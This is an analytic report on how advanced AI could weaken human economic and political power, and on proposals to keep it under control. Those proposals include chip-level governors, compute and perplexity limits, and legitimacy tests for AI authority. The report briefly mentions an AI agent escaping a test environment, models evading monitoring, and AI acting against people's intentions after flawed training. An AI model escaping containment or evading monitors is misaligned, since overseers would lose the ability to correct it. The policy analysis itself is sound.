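| Unlimited (AI replaces workers perfectly) | 1% | 50.5 times | no change |

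When *s* is 2, workers' share falls from 50% to 9%, yet they earn 5.5 times as much. So AI could both raise wages and reduce workers' economic influence. The model leaves out land and energy, which could become expensive enough to make people poorer in absolute terms.

Historical evidence points to a low *s*. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The review found robust evidence that capital in the United States does not easily replace labour, but the studies measured machines that needed people to run them. Trammell accepts this finding but expects *s* to rise above 1 once robots and computers can do all the work. If a few important services still need people, labour's share could rise instead.

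The disagreement is therefore about how complete automation will be, which old estimates of *s* cannot settle. Growth rates may show the answer sooner. Trammell argues that if labour were no longer a bottleneck, each advance in technology could permanently raise the growth rate, whereas the most advanced economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. A lasting acceleration would be a sign that labour was no longer a bottleneck.

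American income figures do not show a fall like the one in the example where *s* is 2. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of US GDP has been around 60% for over a century. Many measures of that share have fallen since about 2000, but the fall began long before AI could do much office work, and high profits in industries with little competition could also explain it.

### States that do not need taxpayers

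A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less financial reason to look after its people. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour with AI would also make it harder to displace those who already hold power.

Oil-rich states are the closest existing comparison. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from resources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services. The correction makes the comparison more useful, because Saudi citizens became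 much richer without gaining the power to vote out their rulers.

Michael Ross tested the connection in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after Ross allowed for other differences such as income. He found some evidence that this is partly because oil revenue lets governments tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces the demand for representation, and partly because it pays for larger security forces.

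Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing different countries may make oil look like the cause of authoritarian rule when the real cause was something else, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800. They found that increased reliance on resources was not associated with a move towards authoritarian rule, and some of their tests suggested the opposite.

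In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis and argued that its long time span had hidden a change. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then took control of the industry, and after that oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely. If Andersen and Ross are right, the damage comes from revenue that a government controls directly and can collect without its citizens' cooperation. Taxes on a few AI companies could provide such revenue.

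Evidence from oil states moderately supports the claim that rulers who need taxpayers less will answer to them less. It more weakly supports the idea that an established democracy would decay, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Every oil state also still needs human soldiers, officials and police officers. AI could reduce that need too, so the oil comparison may understate the danger.

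### Surveillance and protest in China

People who no longer have economic leverage can still hold mass protests, but AI might make this harder by helping the police identify them. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines facial recognition in China. It combines records of almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

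Local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area. It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that buy more cameras may also differ in other ways. The study used the weather to get around this problem, because weather affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

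The paper concludes that the technology suppressed protest, though it acknowledges that it could not estimate the effect directly. Its count of incidents also comes from a database of news reports, so it omits protests that no outlet covered.

The study shows that AI can strengthen a state against its people, which makes it harder for them to resist disempowerment. It does not show that the Chinese state no longer needs its people. China was also authoritarian before it bought the cameras, and courts or a free press might prevent similar use in other countries.

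Companies that won government facial-recognition contracts produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. The government's demand for control helped an industry grow, and the industry could then offer the government better tools. This is a small, real example of the reinforcement that Kulveit and colleagues predict, through which losses of influence spread.

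### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment would be hard to stop even if people noticed it, because their means of stopping it would weaken at the same time. For instance, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profited from automation could use the money to influence legislation and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would earn more and gain more influence.

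What people read, watch and discuss affects what they decide to resist. If AI wrote most of the news and entertainment, and many people also relied on it for companionship, ideas could spread because they suited AI systems and the businesses behind them, regardless of whether they benefited people. People who came to see automation as natural would have little reason to organise against it.

People could begin to lose influence while they are still at work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more productive but their output reflects their human members' values less faithfully, markets will still reward them. Important work could then drift away from human values even though a person had approved every piece of it. Chatbot conversations alone can't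 confirm this prediction about competition between workers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the argument underestimates resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse, but leave out feedback that would slow the process. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because new technology has often led to organised conflict. Opponents mobilise, others mobilise against them, and countries adopt the technology at different speeds.

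People also respond to what they expect. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. Similarly, fear of mass unemployment could lead to strikes or bans well before AI could replace most workers. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by people anticipating advanced AI rather than by the AI itself.

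The criticism weakens any claim that disempowerment is the natural end of current trends. But Jedlička does not show that opponents would win, and some mechanisms in the paper, such as lock-in and emotional attachment to AI, could contribute to disempowerment. Much depends on timing, because workers who strike while their employers still need them have leverage that they may not have ten years later. Early alarm could therefore do more good than a larger movement that came too late.

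### Whether the law could protect owners who do not work

Kulveit posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 January 2025, and Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI, answered the argument the same day. Barnett doesn't deny that people may lose relative power, but asks why this should harm them. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people came to live much better. AI systems might also have interests that deserve moral weight, in which case their rise could be good in itself.

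Another participant, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to trade once machines did everything better. Barnett answered that people could own land, businesses and investments and live on the proceeds, as retirees do now. Barnett also argued that everyone already depends on the law for protection, because the rest of society could easily overpower any one person. Turner doubted that human law could bind superintelligent systems, and asked whether chimpanzees could have written a law that kept people out of their forests.

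The comparison with retirees is helpful but incomplete. Workers support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems will not become pensioners. Retirees can also vote. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, therefore relies on incentives. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20% of it to support old people because the alternatives are worse. Patel thinks AI systems might accept taxes for the same reason, if they benefit from the legal system and the taxes are not too high.

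Some writers would give AI systems legal rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under present law, people and AI systems are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can, so that AI systems would gain more from peaceful trade than from conflict.

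In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi favours similar rights, but points out that Salib and Goldstein picture AI systems that still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres. Assadi's own argument is meant to hold even if AI systems don't want to hire people. It says that AI systems that owned property would hesitate to seize people's, because doing so would make everyone's property less secure, including their own. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* bases this on the logic of coordination rather than on kindness. The argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to a different system of property. They might find a system that protected their own property but not people's. In past slave societies, slaveholders' property was secure even though enslaved people could own almost nothing.

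Even if the law continued to protect property, many people own little. According to Trammell, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Houses, the main asset of many poorer families, would gain little value from automation. These people would need a share of the income from AI, and a government would have to choose to provide it.

Owners of capital could lose influence too. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) draws a more pessimistic lesson from the aristocracy than Barnett does. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the state. But their capital was land, while factories and railways earned the highest returns, and new owners captured most of the growth. Investors today cannot easily buy a share of every promising new company, and shareholders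 usually have far less control than managers.

Beren adds that small losses compound. If the existing owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1% in each round of growth, they have half their original share after 69 rounds. If it halves in each round, which Beren considers closer to historical experience, they have less than 1% of their original share after seven.

This arithmetic matters for human control only if the newcomers are AI systems. If the law lets only people own property, whatever one person loses goes to other people, and humanity's total share stays the same. The rights that Assadi, Salib and Goldstein propose might make AI systems more willing to respect property, but would also let them accumulate it. Beren would prevent this by not creating AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. But managers could still gain control at the owners' expense,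 and if those managers were AI systems, people might legally own everything but make few of the decisions.

Property also depends on the people who make and enforce the law. A legislature can tax investments at 90%, change who may own land, or stop enforcing claims against AI companies, and owners who cannot influence it can only rely on its goodwill. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* defines peaceful disempowerment as a decline in human influence that does not end with people losing all their rights. That would be a tolerable outcome, but the definition does not explain what would secure it.

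A reader of Patel's post argues that a state will keep distributing AI's wealth to people only if they keep very large influence over the state. The reader knows of few or no groups that kept their political power after losing all their economic power. Patel points out that the US government still governs Apple without trouble, but it does so in an economy where people do most of the work and the state needs their support.

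Beren is more hopeful and expects human political power to outlast economic power, with a growing welfare state distributing much of the wealth. If so, people may still control governments for a time after they begin to lose their place in the economy. *Position* argues that taxes on AI should become law before governments lose their reason to pass them. The same deadline would apply to any other legal protection people wanted.

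## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the argument for human control

People who expect AI to weaken their bargaining power have good reason to use that power early. In March 2026 a coalition of American organisations offered them a common programme, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which lists 33 principles for keeping AI under human control. The declaration creates no institution, and most of its principles do not name anyone to enforce them.

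### Who wrote and signed it

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, announced the declaration on 4 March. The institute's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that the coalition wrote the text at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its backers come from opposite ends of American politics and include the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The list of signatories has grown from just over 100 people to 908, plus 313 organisations.

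The organisers present the movement as a reaction against Silicon Valley, and Hardin names no AI developer among the supporters. But Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, has signed. The declaration does include a principle that would deny companies undue influence over their own regulation.

The principles fall under five headings:

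- *Keeping Humans in Charge* (seven principles) covers human control, off-switches and superintelligence.
- *Avoiding Concentration of Power* (six) opposes monopolies and bailouts, and calls for democratic decisions about major changes.
- *Protecting the Human Experience* (seven) deals mostly with children, families and chatbots that pass for people.
- *Human Agency and Liberty* (six) covers privacy and free speech, and rules out legal personhood for AI.
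- *Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies* (seven) would make developers liable for harm, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

The ban on AI personhood conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and sue. Within the coalition, the AFL-CIO's institute endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and added a statement that workers must help decide when and how employers adopt AI. It also rejected the idea that adoption is inevitable.

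### What the poll asked

The declaration's website reports a poll of 1,004 likely US voters from web panels, weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. When asked to choose, 80% wanted humans in charge with strong oversight and limits; 10% wanted fast, lightly regulated AI; and 10% were not sure.

This question combines two issues, so neither option fits someone who wants people to control AI but distrusts regulators. Neither option mentions a cost, such as slower medical research. Hardin also reports that 83% agreed with "Humanity must remain in control of AI", a statement that is hard to disagree with.

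The finding that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe is more informative, because a prohibition would mean giving something up. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a majority looks secure, although web panels are not random samples. The declaration goes further than the poll by also requiring strong public support before the ban ends. The poll covered likely voters in one country, who cannot consent on behalf of humanity.

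### Who would enforce the principles

The declaration's first principle is that humanity must stay in control and people should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI. The second is that people should be able to understand AI systems and override them. Neither specifies which people, so a dictator could satisfy both. A regulator could enforce these principles against a bank or a hospital, but if an army uses the AI, the state would have to enforce them against itself.

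The shutdown principle is easier to check. It requires that operators of powerful AI be able to turn it off promptly, which an inspector could test. However, an operator who is plotting a coup can't be relied on to shut the AI down. The public would be safer if a court or regulator could also order a shutdown and had the technical means to carry it out.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. A legislature could pass such a ban for companies in its own country, but stopping foreign developers would take a treaty. Someone would also have to decide when scientists agreed and how to measure public support. Whoever decided this would hold great power, and every developer would have a reason to influence them.

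The declaration comes closest to describing an institution when it calls for independent overseers who could review highly autonomous systems before development and prohibit them. It does not explain who would appoint or dismiss these overseers.

Some of the principles on concentrated power already have enforcers. Competition authorities can oppose monopolies, and courts can hear claims against developers. A legislature can refuse to bail out a company, but it can later reverse that decision. The hardest principle to enforce is that neither companies nor governments may decide AI's role in society by decree. Only courts, a legislature or voters could hold a government to it, and all three may be weaker after such a decree.

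The declaration currently fails the strength test because it cannot compel anyone. The movement's power depends on whether it can persuade voters and lawmakers.

### The coalition before the midterms

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, *Protect What's Human*, which began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. A separate Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 60 organisations followed a few weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections. One of its founders, Project Liberty, had also backed the declaration.

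In *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*, Reisman (2026) interprets the election results as a mandate for tougher regulation of AI and data centres. That may be right, but people vote for candidates for many reasons, and a general wish for regulation does not settle which rules to adopt. Reisman also observes that earlier efforts were fragmented and underfunded, and favours a loosely federated alliance. Such an alliance would be hard for any one group to capture, but it would struggle to bargain because no leader could promise a government or company that the members would accept a compromise.

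### Aguirre's plan for compute limits

The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, published a much more specific plan, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a year before the declaration. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was general but could do little without supervision. He would encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties or remains under reliable human control.

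His plan would also forbid inherently dangerous designs, such as systems built to copy themselves or escape confinement. For all other systems, the rules would become stricter as the systems become more powerful. At the higher levels, a developer would need a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of serious harm is below a set limit.

| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
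|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case with guarantees, including a permanent off-switch |
| Above either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

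The limits are 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. The first is meant to stop AI from becoming too capable, and the second to stop it from working too fast. Aguirre roughly estimated that in early 2025, a hundred of Nvidia's newest chips, costing about $5 million, could run a model at 10¹⁸ operations per second. Reaching the speed limit would have taken about 10,000 chips and $500 million, so the limit would affect few organisations.

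The main weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with less computing. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of frontier AI, the training limit would have to fall at that rate just to allow the same capability:

limit after *t* years = 10²⁷ ÷ 2.5^*t*

After five years it would be about 10²⁵, the level at which Aguirre would at first require developers only to report what they were doing. Aguirre expects that regulators may have to lower the limit or replace it with limits on capability.

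### How the chips would enforce the limits

Aguirre would build enforcement into the hardware. Each AI chip would contain a secret cryptographic key, and a remote "governor" would use signed messages to check what the chip was doing. A large cluster would need regular permission from the governor to keep running, and would stop without it. Chips could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit cluster size.

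The governor could check a chip's location by timing its response to a signal. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second, so a chip that responds within that time must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Signals from several stations could narrow down the location.

The United States would begin by asking companies to halt any training run above the limit, then require them to register large runs. Later, an international agency would share oversight. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for harm even without negligence, and executives could face personal liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Aguirre hopes this liability would deter companies from building such systems before regulation is ready.

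This plan does much better than the declaration on the strength test, because the governor could switch off the machines of a company that disobeyed. But whoever controlled the governor could also switch off a rival company's or political opponent's data centre. Aguirre acknowledges that national control of computing would look much like nationalisation, though he considers it safer than a merger between a government and the leading AI companies. A useful safeguard he mentions is to require permission from several governors. If any five of seven could approve a cluster, for example, no single governor could shut it down, but any three could block it by refusing together, so the safeguard would depend on who appointed the governors.

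### His answer to the worry about concentrated power

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, Aguirre argues that the most important remedy for concentration of power is preventing AGI and superintelligence, because such systems would concentrate power in whoever controlled them, or in the systems themselves if nobody did. He is sceptical of relying on open models, which anyone can download, because users can remove their safeguards and because free operating systems have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google.

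He would instead spread the benefits of less powerful AI. Governments or non-profits could develop public systems, and a public fund could own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. AI assistants would have a legal duty of loyalty to their users, as lawyers do to their clients.

These measures would help with economic power, and a loyal assistant could help a citizen deal with a large bureaucracy. But they do less to restrain the agency that controls the chips. A dividend gives people income but no way to dismiss an official who abuses the power to grant permission.

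### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should give people more power and that companies should keep building smarter systems, but that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

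Aguirre would limit the computing used to train and run a model, whereas Altman and Brockman would limit how capable it becomes. A capability limit should hold up better as training becomes more efficient. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do argue that companies need shared rules so that careful ones do not fall behind. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped a test environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

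In *People must remain in control of the future*, the technology writer Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too strong, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a release if an outsider judged the demonstration. Downes would be nearly right if each developer judged its own.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

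log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = *e*^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. Its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were one of four equally likely options. Better predictions give lower scores.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this measure on 22 November and published the company's scores. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These must be log-perplexities, because perplexity cannot be less than 1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed score until they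 can understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

Comparing companies on this measure is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. For example, if two models predict the same passage equally well, the negative logarithms might add up to 130 for each. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens would score 1.0, while one that uses 200 would score 0.65 and appear to have passed Pachocki's threshold. Scoring per character would remove this difference, but developers would also have to agree on the text to use.

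Perplexity has a larger gap in what it covers. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the published data and released Anthropic's own, but raised three objections to using the measure as a limit.

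Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results on tasks such as solving science problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives two examples from Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but on Anthropic's combined measure of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on capability, at 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

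Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. They could change their training methods, at almost no cost, so that the model scored worse but remained just as capable.

The third concerns incentives. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

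A limit might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared downloadable reasoning models with similar pretraining scores. Their capability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall. At that rate, a year's normal progress would take about 1.9 years (1 ÷ 0.52), though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit pushed them to work harder on other kinds of training.

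Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Tracking that speedup could give early warning of the runaway lead that worries Cotra. But these measurements would help restrain a company only if someone could act on the results.

### Why people should keep the final say

All these proposals assume that people should remain in control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman argue people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Their concern assumes that human control matters even when AI is perfectly aligned.

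One argument for human control is based on consent. The political philosopher John Rawls held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essential parts all reasonable citizens could accept, for reasons they can understand. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) applies a similar standard to AI companies. Nobody voted for them to build a technology that could replace most workers, and Lovely argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build it at all.

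People also need to hold decision-makers accountable. Voters can remove a minister who closes the wrong hospital, and a court can make the minister explain the decision. It is much less clear what it would mean to punish an AI system. If the system made the decision alone, victims might be unable to blame anyone who could have acted differently.

The third argument, which depends least on any theory of democracy, is that human control lets people correct an AI system's mistakes. A system that makes excellent decisions today may have a subtle flaw in its goals, or circumstances may change in ways it handles badly. People can limit the damage if they can still overrule the system, but one early error could become permanent if they have given up that ability.

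One argument against insisting on human control is that humans make many poor decisions. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, because he thinks many voters are incompetent. Democracies already give some decisions to central banks and constitutional courts because they expect better results. If an AI system could prevent wars or allocate medical care far better than any government, insisting on human control could cause many deaths.

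Another philosopher, David Estlund, replies that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but cannot force the patient to eat it. This reply is strongest when the decision mainly affects the person making it, and weaker when a government's bad decision will kill people who had no say in it.

Some supporters of human control do not rule out giving it up. Aguirre would allow humanity to decide later, after wide discussion, that machines would run the world better. The declaration calls human control non-negotiable but lets people choose whether to delegate decisions. Neither explains how a later generation could reverse its decision to hand over control if the machines refused.

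### The November 2026 dispute about Anthropic

This disagreement became public on 25 November, when Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were pushing back against a view held inside Anthropic. Lovely quotes Axios as saying it is a common view at Anthropic that humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* describes the view more cautiously, saying that some employees believed people would eventually hand over such power and sometimes should.

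The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied holding this view. He called government by AI a "terrible idea" and said the case against autocracy applied to it too. He argued that societies should not sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Earlier that month, Altman had warned against surrendering decisions to AI, as Free Press Journal reported in *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*.

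Amodei's denial makes his own position clear but does not settle what his employees believe. The Axios report relied on unnamed sources, and the executives who objected work for Anthropic's competitors. Lovely also mentions a presentation slide from several years ago, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but a slide that old is weak evidence of what the company wants now.

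Amodei distinguishes government by AI from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving, designing medicines and writing software. This distinction is easy to draw for driving, but harder for the work of tax inspectors and loan officers, who make judgements about other people. If AI replaced enough of them, it would make many of a state's decisions even though nobody had voted to put it in charge.

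Lovely mainly criticizes Amodei for treating democratic control as something for later. In a television interview in September, Amodei said that a combination of elected governments might oversee the technology, but that arranging this would take years. He has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. On that timetable, companies could be making the most important decisions before the governments were ready. Amodei wants several governments involved because he thinks one alone could abuse AI as easily as a company could. This is a serious concern, since nonplus attributes more than half of the estimated risk of extreme concentration to heads of government. But it does not explain who should be in charge until the governments are ready.

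### Whether a superintelligent authority could be legitimate

Suppose a society did want to put a superintelligent system in charge of one limited area of policy. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether its authority could be legitimate, using six conditions:

- *Legitimacy:* there is a good justification for its right to rule, beyond its superior ability.
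- *Accountability:* it has to explain its decisions and can face consequences for them.
- *Corrigibility:* human institutions can correct it or shut it down.
- *Non-domination:* people can effectively challenge it, so that it has no unchecked power to interfere in their lives.
- *Subsidiarity:* it acts only where more local institutions cannot do the job.
- *Resilience:* it does not fail catastrophically under stress.

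Rost finds structural failures in four of them. Better institutional design may address two of these, subsidiarity and resilience. For example, courts could enforce the limits of the system's authority. But there would still be constant pressure to expand that authority, because a system that did everything better would always seem the right choice for one more task.

Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, require new political theory. People cannot accept the reasons for a decision if they cannot understand them. And according to the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it, as when a slave has a kind master. On this view, a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would still dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it.

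The comparison with central banks also weakens. A legislature can question a central bank's governor, economists can criticise the bank's forecasts, and a court can review its conduct. If one of these checks fails, the others may still work. With a superintelligent authority, all these checks would depend on people's ability to judge what the system was doing, so they could fail together.

Rost requires a system to meet all six conditions, but admits that no existing institution of this kind meets them perfectly. A supporter of AI government could therefore call the standard unfair. The supporter could also cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people could judge an AI government by its results without following its reasoning. A patient can judge a surgeon this way, by asking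 how many earlier patients recovered. A fifty-year economic plan would be much harder to judge, because by the time the results were known it might be too late to choose another.

Rost's argument concerns machines that give orders, but advice from machines can have a similar effect, as it did on the fictional Oversight Council that relied on Apex AI's models. A law that reserves final decisions for people would have the same weakness unless those people had independent ways to check the advice they got from AI.

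## The United States government and AI companies in 2026

People's right to overrule machines means little unless an institution can enforce it. An elected government is the obvious candidate because it already has courts, police and the power to tax, and voters can dismiss its leaders. But nonplus estimates that most of the danger comes from heads of government, so the institution best placed to restrain AI companies also needs limits on its own power. In 2026 the US government signed a voluntary safety agreement with six AI companies while fighting one of them in court.

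### A dispute over two contract terms

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to an appeals court's account, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

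In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said publicly that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The department answered that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

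The department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department just as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. But the government went much further, ordering federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and telling military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. That label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

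### What the courts decided

Anthropic won its case in California but lost in Washington. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California found the supply chain risk designation "illegal and baseless", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin concluded that the department had no credible threat to act on and was retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising its negotiating position. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the department free to drop Claude but not to use powers outside the contract to punish the company for saying no. Lin permanently blocked the punitive measures.

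On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. This case concerned the department's use of a 2018 law on government supply chain security to exclude Claude from its own information systems and those its contractors run for it. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in those systems posed a national security risk that the law covers. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, takes the ruling as confirming Hegseth's main point, that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

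Both rulings accept that the department can refuse to use Claude, but they differ sharply on whether it had good grounds for calling Claude a security risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the exclusion stood after the September ruling and that Anthropic was weighing its options. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A cautious contractor might therefore give up Claude in its civilian work too, although the appeals court's decision does not require this.

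### Resisting abuse or overruling voters

One can read the dispute as a company resisting abuse. A contract term against autonomous warfare preserves a little of the protection that comes from soldiers being able to refuse orders. The department's promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it seems to, because the law has not kept up with AI. For example, US agencies can buy some data on people's movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn millions of such records into a detailed account of each person's life. If the government can also ruin a company that objects, the next company probably won't object.

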